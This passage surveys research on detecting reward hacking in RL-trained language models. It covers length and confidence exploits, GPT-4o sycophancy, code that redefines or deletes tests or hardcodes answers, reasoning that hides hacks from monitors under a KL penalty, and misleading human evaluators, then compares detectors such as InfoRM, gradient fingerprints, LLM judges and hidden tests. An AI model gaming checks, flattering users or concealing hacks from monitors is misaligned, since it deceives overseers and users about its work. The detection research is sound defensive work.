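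Raising the penalty's weight from 0.04 to 0.12 cut the average WebGPT answer from 230 tokens to 120, but RLCD answers grew from 94 to 97. The main problem was the reward model, whose scores on WebGPT had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Balancing the training data by length removed the correlation but cut the reward model's accuracy from 61.5 to 52.6 per cent, barely better than guessing, which suggests it had learned little besides length.

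Models still exploit writing style, especially length, and the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls this the most common form of reward hacking. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary GRPO with a reward model doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on a chat benchmark, from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. A method that rescales the reward kept the average at 1,178 tokens while the benchmark score rose from 77.2 to 92.8, so the improvement didn't require longer answers.

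Some newer reward models are instead biased against long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, using correct answers of about 170 words and versions padded to about 480. An older model scored the padded answers higher. Several recent models, whose developers had selected training data to remove the bias towards length, penalised padding so much that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

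Correcting for length can also push the policy towards another exploit. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct using GRPO and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 units of reward for every 100 tokens, with four runs for each setting. The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the policy also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so RL alone didn't cause these changes.

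Fein and colleagues tested five reward models, including the one used in that experiment. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure". This plausibly explains why the policy became more confident once it could no longer gain reward from length.

Perplexity under the base model would miss both exploits. It is averaged per token, so a long answer scores about the same as a short one in the same style. The confident "The answer is Lima" is also just as ordinary as the hedged "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is Lima". Total KL may rise with length, but it also rises when longer answers are better, so a rise doesn't distinguish the length exploit from real improvement.

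### Flattery

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter ChatGPT users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later.

The update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, reposted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. People often like being agreed with at the time, even if it is bad for them later.

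OpenAI's update did well on the usual evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers who read the model's outputs and talked to it said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive results, which it later called the wrong decision.

The company doesn't report any perplexity measurements, but they probably wouldn't have helped. Agreement and encouragement are common in the text that base models learn from. If a user writes that quitting a job without savings is a brave idea, a reply that agrees may even be easier to predict than one that objects. An inspector could look for flattery without relying on perplexity, by giving the policy two versions of the same question in which the user holds opposite opinions and checking whether it endorses both.

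### Code that games its tests

Programs can earn full marks without solving the problem. In experiments by Zhao's team, for example, the policy defined its own version of run_tests. A program can also return fixed answers for the inputs in the tests, or handle only the easy cases if the tests contain no others.

These exploits resemble normal code, so a base model assigns them low perplexity. Public code contains many short functions that do nothing and many special cases such as "if n == 7: return 13". Suppose an honest 300-token program averages 0.6 nats per token, for a perplexity of 1.82. The policy adds a 12-token replacement for the test function. The first token has a surprisal of 7 nats, because a new function is unlikely at that point, and the other eleven average 0.6. The perplexity of the whole program rises only to 1.86.

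The token with a surprisal of 7 nats would stand out on a plot, but so would an unusual variable name. An inspector who knows how the grader works can recognise the replacement at once, and detectors designed for code can run the program on other tests. The fixed answers are harder to spot because a reader may not know which inputs the grader uses.

### When a KL penalty changes only the reasoning

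A hack is easier to find if the policy describes it in its reasoning. In experiments from June 2026, researchers found that a KL penalty can remove these descriptions while the policy keeps hacking.

Two open models, Olmo-3-32b and Qwen-2.5-32b, were trained on programming problems that they could solve less than 2 per cent of the time. The reward depended on passing the tests, and the grader had three loopholes. The system prompt contained a description of the loopholes and a request not to use them, but the models learned to use them anyway.

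The researchers then used a language model to check whether the reasoning matched the code. They called reasoning *unfaithful* if, for example, it described an honest attempt but the code contained a hack.

| Model | Runs for each setting | Without a KL penalty | With a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-32b | 3 | Mostly faithful | Consistently less faithful |
| Qwen-2.5-32b | 1 | About 70% unfaithful | Nearly 100% unfaithful |

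The researchers attribute this to the reward, which depends on the code and not on the reasoning. If the policy can write the hack without discussing it first, discussing it earns no extra reward. The KL penalty favours reasoning that resembles the reference model's, which is usually about solving the problem. A small penalty was enough, making up only 2 to 3 per cent of the training loss at β = 0.02.

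To test this, they applied the penalty only to the code. The rate of unfaithful reasoning fell by about half, which supports the explanation but suggests that something else contributed too. The penalty on the code may have indirectly affected the reasoning, since the same network writes both. Subtracting 0.5 from the reward for unfaithful reasoning made nearly all the reasoning faithful, even though a successful hack still earned 4.

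These results suggest a problem with scoring reasoning under the reference model. Unfaithful reasoning had a much lower KL divergence than faithful reasoning, so it would probably look more normal.

The researchers are cautious about how far this applies because the same three easy hacks worked on every problem, and they don't know whether the leading AI companies use KL penalties in this kind of training. The several commercial models they tested could almost always come up with known exploits without reasoning, so at least that condition seems realistic.

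Removing the penalty might increase misaligned behaviour in other settings. Models that hacked with faithful reasoning showed about three times as much misaligned behaviour in other tests as models that hacked with unfaithful reasoning. The researchers suggest that reasoning openly about hacks may teach a model to misbehave more generally. They are also unsure whether rewarding faithful reasoning is safe, because a policy could learn to satisfy the judge without reasoning faithfully.

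### Staying close to the base model

A strict KL limit doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a policy can stay close to a base model and still do things that the people the base model learned from would never do.

They argue that pretraining teaches a base model to give a reasonable probability to what people write, but doesn't ensure that it gives a negligible probability to everything they would never write. Suppose that people never take a certain action, but the base model gives it a probability of 1 per cent because it has too little evidence to rule it out. A policy that takes the action 1 per cent of the time can have a KL divergence of zero from the base model, even though its divergence from people's behaviour is infinite.

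The problem is worst in new situations. Cohen and colleagues analyse an idealised base model that assigns weight to every computer program that could have produced its training data, with more weight on shorter programs. Any program that predicts human behaviour well has a variant with one added instruction, which is to switch to maximising reward after some event that has never happened. The two programs make the same predictions before the event, so no amount of past data can distinguish them.

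If the extra instruction takes Δ bits to write, the switching programs keep at least a fraction 2^(−Δ) of the weight. A policy that follows the switch therefore has a KL divergence of at most about Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats, however long it continues. If Δ is 1,000 bits, the bound is about 693 nats in total, which is less than 0.001 nats per token over a million tokens.

More training data helps very little, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. The argument requires high-reward behaviour to be both simple to describe and bad, but it doesn't require the heavy-tailed reward errors that Kwa's team studied.

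To see whether anything similar happens in practice, the researchers had Mixtral-8x7B, an open base model, write both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student. They used RL to train a policy for the teacher's lines, with the same base model as the reference. A classifier rewarded the teacher for positive replies from the student, on a scale from 0 to 1. The policy's architecture capped the total KL at 10 or 20 nats per 256-token conversation.

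The policy learned to send empty messages. The student usually replied with an empty message too, and the classifier gave each of these replies a neutral score of 0.5. Because empty messages are short, the policy could collect many of these rewards in one conversation. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few empty messages. After those, the base model assigned high probability to further empty messages, so each one added very little to the KL.

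GPT-3.5 preferred the base model's conversations to those with the 20-nat policy 89 per cent of the time, and to those with the 10-nat policy 85 per cent. A limit of 10 nats lets a policy always produce a pattern that has a probability of 1 in 22,000 under the base model. The researchers doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who keeps saying nothing to a student, so the base model probably overestimates how common such simple patterns are.

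They also made the conversations longer without raising the KL limit. Silence remained about as common at 10 nats and became more common at 20, although the KL per token had fallen. They therefore recommend looking at total KL. Perplexity is also a per-token average, so it has the same weakness.

Real language models are far from the idealised one in the proof, and the experiment tests only part of the argument. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't show the best policies for a reward are generally simple. A silent conversation is easy to detect by counting repeated lines, so the experiment is better evidence that a tight KL limit can permit bad behaviour than that the behaviour will be hard to notice.

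### What readers miss

Reading the outputs should reveal silence or flattery, but a convincing wrong answer can fool the reader as well. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* with 35 evaluators for reading comprehension and 10 for programming. They had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of around 5,000 tokens, or ten minutes to judge a program. The evaluators did not know whether an output came from before or after RL.

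| Task and reward | Rise in approval after RL | Wrong outputs accepted before RL | Wrong outputs accepted after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely rose in any of the three. In one wrong answer about academic publishing, the policy invented economic statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason for agreeing. A base model would probably assign low perplexity to such a passage, since real articles are full of statistics.

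The RL-trained programs were more tangled and had fewer helper functions, so evaluators relied on simple tests they wrote themselves. Wrong programs often passed all these tests. In one comparison, the RL-trained model's code passed 26.8 per cent of the dataset's tests, while the starting model's code passed 58.3 per cent. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the RL-trained programs but made more mistakes.

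In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and argue that flaws in the set-up probably produced much of the effect. In the reading task, the reward model never received the passage, so it could score arguments only on how plausible they sounded. The policy received a passage so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, about 88 per cent of the training questions were impossible to answer from it, so the policy could learn to be persuasive but could hardly learn to be correct.

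A rerun of the version with the general reward model, using the original set-up, reproduced the rise in reward without a rise in accuracy. When both models had the full passage, Llama 3.1 replaced Llama 2, and the policy reasoned before answering, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. With the new model and prompts but shortened passages, the policy learned very little but didn't hack the reward, so the shortened passages weren't enough on their own to cause the hacking.

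The code for the programming task cut off about 35 per cent of the prompts and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs. Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun that task, the task-specific reward model or the human study. They don't dispute that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people.

The original researchers replied that they had limited the information deliberately. Real evaluators often can't check a long article in the time they have, and they meant the reward model to have the same weakness. The researchers added that they never rewarded or trained the model to deceive people, and that shortened inputs are common in popular RL libraries.

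The human study is good evidence that people in a hurry accept fluent wrong answers from a policy whose reward model had no way to check the facts, but much weaker evidence that a well-built training run would produce such a policy. An inspector should therefore find out what information the reward model receives, and give readers the full source and enough time to check it.

Counting how often the policy chose each letter would also have helped here. In their reproduction, Chandna and colleagues noticed that the policy chose the same letter, either A or B, in about 98 per cent of its answers. Each argument might have convinced a reader on its own, but the repeated letter showed that the policy wasn't answering the questions.

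### Where perplexity is still informative

The perplexity check is most useful when the reward doesn't depend on whether the text is readable. Examples include small sentiment classifiers, automatic translation metrics, and reward models trained on a narrow set of outputs. If β is also small, gibberish is a likely exploit, and normal perplexity among the highest-reward outputs is fairly good evidence that the model isn't using it.

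Large reward models are less likely to favour gibberish, but in their search, Bukharin's team still found strange text that these models overrate, so the check remains worth running. When users or a capable language model supply the reward, they will usually reject gibberish, so normal perplexity is little evidence against reward hacking.

For verifiable rewards, the usefulness of perplexity for detecting hacking depends on which part of the output the program checks. Nonsense is unlikely to pass a unit test, so the perplexity of the code is a poor guide to hacking. The grader may ignore the reasoning before the code, and that reasoning can drift into other languages or stray symbols. Perplexity can detect that drift, but not whether the reasoning is faithful.

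The kind of hack also depends on the policy's ability, because RL can only reinforce what the policy samples. A weak model that can't solve a task may never sample a clever hack either, and is more likely to find a crude one, such as a stray symbol or a fixed template. This fits the results from Hollinsworth's team, where the smallest models had the highest scores for artifacts and templates. A strong model can sample working exploits in clean code and persuasive prose from the start.

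Normal perplexity is therefore much stronger evidence against reward hacking in a small model trained against a sentiment classifier than in a strong coding agent. A top-reward output with very high perplexity is worth investigating in either case.

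## How other detectors compare

An inspector needs evidence other than the text's probability to catch exploits written in ordinary text. Researchers have tried a reward model's internal representation of each output, the policy's gradients, the judgement of other language models, and tests hidden from the policy. None of the five papers below compares its detector with base-model perplexity on the same outputs, but their results give some idea of which exploits each detector catches and what resources it needs.

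### Outliers in a reward model's representation

A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers before reducing it to one score. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, look for answers whose numbers are unusual. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each answer to 128 or 256 numbers, called its latent representation, and computes the score from those alone. Training maximises

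I(S; Y) − b · I(X; S|Y)

Here X is the text, S is the latent representation, Y is the labellers' preference, and I is mutual information. I(S; Y) is high if the representation predicts preferences well. The other term, with weight b, penalises any further information about the text, so the representation should keep little that doesn't help predict preferences.

Detection takes four steps:

1. Run InfoRM on the reference model's outputs and the policy's outputs, and record each representation s.
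2. Compute the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the reference representations. Then compute each policy output's squared Mahalanobis distance, d² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ).
3. Convert d² to a p-value, which is the chance that a reference output would be at least that far from the mean. If the reference representations are normally distributed in k dimensions, d² follows a chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom.
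4. Flag outputs with p below 0.01. The flagged share is the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP).

For example, suppose the representation has only two numbers, which vary independently around zero among the reference outputs, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.2. In two dimensions, p = exp(−d²/2).

| Policy output | Ordinary distance from the mean | d² | p | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 4 | 0.14 | No |
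| (0, 1) | 1 | 25 | 0.000004 | Yes |

The output at (0, 1) is closer to the mean, but reference outputs rarely vary that much in that direction. On Llama2-7B, Mahalanobis distance clearly separated hacked answers from the rest, while ordinary distance and cosine distance did not.

If 240 of 1,600 policy outputs have p below 0.01, MOP is 15 per cent. For an unchanged policy, MOP should be about 1 per cent, just as 1 per cent of reference outputs are above their own 99th percentile of perplexity. Both methods measure how unusual an output is, not how bad it is.

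InfoRM's representation summarises the whole answer, so it can reflect choices that barely change the perplexity. A needless refusal is ordinary English with a normal perplexity, but it may be far from the reference model's answers in InfoRM's representation. Mahalanobis distance also grows with deviation in any direction, so it doesn't need a separate lower threshold for loops. However, the representation may not reflect a few stray symbols in a long story if labellers' choices never depended on them, while the story's least probable tokens would still reveal them.

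The p-value also relies on more assumptions than a percentile does. With 128 dimensions, Σ has 8,256 separate entries to estimate. Even if the representations are exactly normally distributed, an estimate from 1,600 reference outputs would give about 6 per cent of new reference outputs a p-value below 0.01, instead of the expected 1 per cent. Miao and colleagues also discard extreme reference outputs to make the distribution closer to normal, which could add false alarms. It is therefore safer to compare the policy's MOP with the MOP of a fresh set of reference outputs.

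Miao and colleagues tested the method on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and on 15 datasets. GPT-4 labelled an answer as hacked if it was severely repetitive, needlessly cautious or largely off topic. In plots for every model and dataset, these answers were much further from the reference outputs than other answers were. MOP stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. In runs with an ordinary reward model, using MOP to decide when to stop gave better win rates than adding a KL penalty.

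An inspector can't tell from plots how many hacks a given threshold would miss. The labels also covered only faults that GPT-4 could see in the text, so the results are weak evidence about wrong answers that look convincing.

The main drawback is having to train InfoRM on preference data. InfoRM doesn't have to supply the run's reward, since the researchers also used it to monitor policies trained with other reward models. But the method doesn't work on an ordinary reward model's representation, where outliers did not reliably correspond to hacks. The researchers also use the distance as a penalty during RL, and in such a run a low MOP is weaker evidence that the policy is sound.

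### Gradients of the policy's reasoning

In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) study hacks that are not visible in the model's written reasoning. In their math task, the prompt contains the correct answer disguised as a problem ID. The policy can use that number while writing a plausible solution that never mentions it.

Their method, GRIFT, uses the policy to compute the output's total negative log-probability, which is the sum in the perplexity formula. GRIFT uses the gradient of this sum rather than its size. The gradient shows how the policy's weights would have to change to make the output more probable. The researchers hypothesize that using a loophole and solving the problem involve different computations, so their gradients differ even when the texts look alike.

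Gradients for every weight would be too large to work with. GRIFT therefore selects the five layers that change the policy's internal state the most, attaches small adapters to them, and computes gradients only for the adapters. It then uses a random projection to compress these gradients into a vector of 1,024 numbers, which it scales to length 1 to make a *fingerprint*.

A standard clustering method, k-means, then divides the fingerprints into two groups. A person or a strong language model reads the 16 outputs nearest each group's centre to decide which group is the honest one. Each output's hacking score is

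exp(−d_hack) / [exp(−d_hack) + exp(−d_honest)]

where d_hack and d_honest are its squared distances from the two centres. An output with distances of 0.4 and 0.9 scores 0.62.

Because the researchers had planted the hints, they could check the results by replacing each hint with a wrong answer. If a response was correct with the true hint but not with the false one, they counted it as a hack. They did the same for a programming task. For the third task, multiple-choice logic questions where a policy can earn the reward by guessing, GPT-5 judged whether the reasoning supported the answer.

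The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of flags that are correct with the share of hacks caught. The truncation method cuts the reasoning short at several points and checks how early the policy can give a rewarded answer.

| Task | Gradient fingerprints | Truncation | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | About 80% | About 60% | About 40% |
| Programming | About 80% | About 60% | About 10% |
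| Mathematics, early in training | 76–77% | At most 53% | At most 43% |

The judges were Qwen2.5 models with 32 or 72 billion parameters, so a current model would probably do better. F1 also depends on how common hacks are. In one sample of logic answers, 226 of 258 were hacks, so flagging every answer would give an F1 of 93 per cent for hacks. The differences between methods are therefore more informative than the scores themselves.

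Word, character and sentence counts could not separate hacked responses from honest ones. At step 5 of the mathematics run, hacked responses averaged 299 words and honest ones 288. At step 10, hacked responses were the shorter ones, averaging 282 words against 292. Character and sentence counts reversed in the same way. On logic questions, hacked responses were longer at both steps, but by no more than 5 per cent on any count.

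Grouping the mathematics responses by text embeddings, which represent meaning as numbers, gave an F1 of only 58 per cent at both steps. Base-model perplexity would probably also do badly on these responses because they read like normal solutions, but this is a guess.

Fingerprints work best early in a run. On mathematics, F1 fell to 67 per cent at step 15 and to 16 per cent at step 20, when 92 per cent of responses were hacks. K-means tends to make groups of similar size, so it splits the hacks between the two groups when there are few honest responses left.

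The group labelled honest can also contain many hacks. On the programming task, the language model that labelled the groups judged at least 94 per cent of its sample from this group to be honest. In the test with false hints, the honest share was between 55 and 59 per cent, compared with about 9 per cent in the other group. A fingerprint is therefore more useful for deciding which outputs to read first than for ruling out hacking in a given output.

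GRIFT needs the policy's weights and a backward pass for each output, so it can't be used on closed models. Wang and colleagues report an average of 2.8 minutes per sample for a 4-billion-parameter model. That seems very slow for one backward pass, so the figure may cover a larger batch. An inspector who already suspects a particular hint can replace it with a wrong answer, as the researchers did, instead of computing gradients.

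### Judges that read one output at a time

A language model can act as a judge without access to the policy's weights or any training data. For the benchmark *RH-Detect*, researchers collected examples from eleven public datasets and tested six inexpensive models on 5,021 outputs from six of those datasets. Each judge read the task and the output, then estimated the probability of reward hacking from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as a flag.

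AUROC in the table is the chance that a judge gives a random hack a higher estimate than a random clean output. The agent transcripts come from two datasets, MALT and TRACE, in which a model uses tools over many turns.

| Judge | AUROC | Clean outputs flagged | Accuracy, agent transcripts | Accuracy, other outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 3.5% | 80.2% | 96.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 2.2% | 82.5% | 95.9% |
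| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.960 | 9.4% | Not tested on MALT | Not reported |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 6.4% | 81.2% | 91.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 6.2% | 76.2% | 88.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 35.3% | 83.0% | 73.6% |

The four strongest judges, excluding Grok, had hack detection rates 25 to 28 percentage points lower on agent transcripts than on other outputs. The transcripts' length may explain the drop, but they also contain different kinds of hack and were labelled by different methods, so the cause is unclear. GPT-5 Nano did better on the transcripts than on other outputs. Its estimates were generally too high, which an inspector could partly correct by setting the threshold from reference outputs, as with perplexity.

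The same four judges were 91 to 95 per cent accurate on outputs that gamed the grader through style, such as a recommendation letter stuffed with superlatives because the grader counts positive words. They were only 54 to 72 per cent accurate when the hack interfered with the test environment, for example by changing a timeout, but there were at most 43 such examples.

About half of the benchmark's outputs are hacks, far more than in most runs. Gemini's accuracy and false-alarm rate imply that it caught about 89 per cent of them. In the earlier example of 16 hacks among 1,600 outputs, a judge with the same error rates would catch about 14 hacks and flag about 35 clean outputs. As with perplexity, judging only the high-reward outputs would avoid most of these false alarms.

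A judge's performance also depends on what it reads. Removing the policy's reasoning raised the AUROC of a small judge, Qwen3.5-4B, from 0.779 to 0.849, but lowered that of Qwen 3.5 Flash, tested on a smaller set, from 0.977 to 0.950. Both scored about 0.65 when given only the reasoning. It is worth testing a judge with and without the reasoning on a few labelled examples before relying on it.

Training a judge on known hacks helps less reliably. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on five of the datasets at a time and tested it on the sixth. Its AUROC rose on five of the six held-out datasets, by up to 0.24, but fell from 0.869 to 0.729 on School of Reward Hacks, a set of short tasks with gameable scoring rules. A fine-tuned judge may therefore be worse than the original model at recognising an unfamiliar exploit.

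### Judges that read outputs in groups

On the TRACE benchmark, one of the two sources of agent transcripts, GPT-5.2 scored 45 per cent when it read transcripts singly and 63 per cent when it read them in groups. Deshpande and colleagues define this score, which they call a detection rate, as the average of the F1 scores for hacked and honest transcripts, so it isn't the share of hacks that GPT-5.2 caught. With 268 hacked and 249 honest transcripts, random guessing would score about 50 per cent, which is better than GPT-5.2 did when it read transcripts singly.

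Claude Opus 4.5 never flagged an honest transcript but missed most of the hacks, likely because it was too cautious. Its score rose by 34 points when it read ten transcripts at a time, the largest improvement of any model. The other transcripts may give a cautious judge a standard of normal behaviour to compare each one against.

Grouping may not be the only way to get this improvement. The cheaper judges in *RH-Detect* read one transcript at a time and were 76 to 83 per cent accurate on TRACE and MALT combined. Their prompt asked for a probability, so the wording of the prompt may matter as much as the size of the group.

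Deshpande and colleagues also measured how well the models could name the type of hack. The models improved most when they were given groups of five transcripts instead of single ones, and groups of ten helped little more. They did best when 90 per cent of the transcripts in a group were honest, the highest share tested, so an inspector can mix one or two high-reward outputs with eight or nine from the reference model.

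The models were good at naming mechanical hacks, such as edited tests, and much worse at naming hacks that depended on context, such as using leaked information. Human readers did well on both. The models often excused a hack because the user in the transcript had accepted the result, or because the agent had been open about what it was doing. A judge's instructions can warn against both mistakes.

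A second judge may not help much. The three best models agreed on 90.9 per cent of transcripts, so they probably miss many of the same hacks.

### Hidden tests for code

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) compares ways of detecting hacks in code. It gives coding agents 154 hard programming problems, each in a folder with the visible tests and the script that runs them. It hides 30 per cent of each problem's tests, up to ten. A program that only stores the visible answers should pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones.

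The researchers separated hacks, such as stored answers, from *heuristic solutions*, which work for some inputs but don't solve the problem in general. For example, a heuristic solution might solve small inputs by brute force and return 0 for all large ones. The table shows results, converted from percentages to numbers of runs, for Claude Code with Sonnet 4 and Codex with GPT-5 on the 145 problems with sound tests.

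| Test result | Legitimate attempts | Heuristic solutions | Reward hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed all tests | 173 | 3 | 0 |
| Passed visible tests, failed a hidden one | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Failed a visible test | 79 | 25 | 2 |

The usual warning sign of reward hacking is a program that passes the visible tests but fails a hidden one. Here, this check flagged eight runs: two hacks, three heuristic solutions and three honest mistakes. The three programs with honest mistakes each failed only one hidden test, so requiring two failures would have removed those false alarms, but it might also have missed a hack.

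Two of the four hacks failed even the visible tests. (This count comes from the paper's table; its text gives three.) In these runs, Claude Code stored the answers to only a few tests. If the reward depends on passing every visible test, such a program gets no reward and will never appear in the high-reward slice. The same is true of 25 of the 31 heuristic solutions.

Although RL doesn't reinforce an exploit that earns no reward, the attempt shows that the policy already samples that kind of exploit, and a later attempt may succeed. Anyone inspecting a coding run should therefore read some of the failed outputs too.

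Gabor and colleagues also showed language models each problem with its final program and asked whether the program was a hack, a heuristic or a legitimate attempt. On problems with sound tests, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no known errors. GPT-5 made one, flagging a legitimate program because it had an adjustable parameter. These results are based on only 12 hacks, and people reviewed 27 problems, nearly all of which an automated method had flagged. A hack that every method missed would not count as an error.

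A third method checks whether the agent changed the test files. Gemini CLI edited the test script once and deleted it in several other runs, but its programs were correct every time. The researchers suspect that training taught it to clean up after itself. File checks are still worth running because they take almost no effort, and a judge that reads only the final program can't detect changes to the tests.

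The other nine problems had faulty tests, most of which accepted only one of several correct answers. Codex stored answers for four of these nine, compared with one of the 145 problems with sound tests. So problems whose tests reject correct programs are a good place to start looking for hacks.

### Choosing what to run

For a chat model trained against a reward model, the easiest addition to the perplexity check is a judge that reads high-reward outputs in groups with reference outputs. Hidden tests and a judge suit code best, with some failed programs included. InfoRM and gradient fingerprints take more work to set up, so they make the most sense for teams that train many similar models.

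An inspector can also make the comparison missing from these papers by having each detector flag the same number of outputs, say 50, and having people check them all without knowing which detector chose them. The detector with more confirmed hacks is better for that run, but this comparison doesn't count hacks that both detectors miss.

| Detector | Exploits caught | Exploits missed | Cost | Data needed |
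|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-model perplexity, for comparison | Gibberish and, with a lower threshold, long loops | Most fluent exploits | One forward pass per output | Reference outputs |
| InfoRM and MOP | Repetition, needless caution, off-topic answers | Possibly stray symbols and convincing errors | Training a reward model, then one pass per output | Preference data and many reference outputs |
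| Gradient fingerprints | Use of hidden hints, lucky guesses | Many hacks once they dominate the run | One backward pass per output through the policy | Policy weights and 32 outputs to label |
| Judge, one output at a time | Style gaming, edited graders | More than usual in long agent transcripts | One model call per output | A prompt, and ideally some labelled examples |
| Judge, outputs in groups | Edited tests and other mechanical hacks | Many hacks that depend on context | Long inputs, with about ten transcripts per call | Mostly honest outputs for comparison |
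| Hidden tests | Stored answers that pass the visible tests | Heuristics that pass every test, hacks that fail the visible ones | Running each program again | Tests that the policy has never seen |
| File checks | Edited or deleted tests | Anything inside the program itself | Almost none | A copy of the original files |
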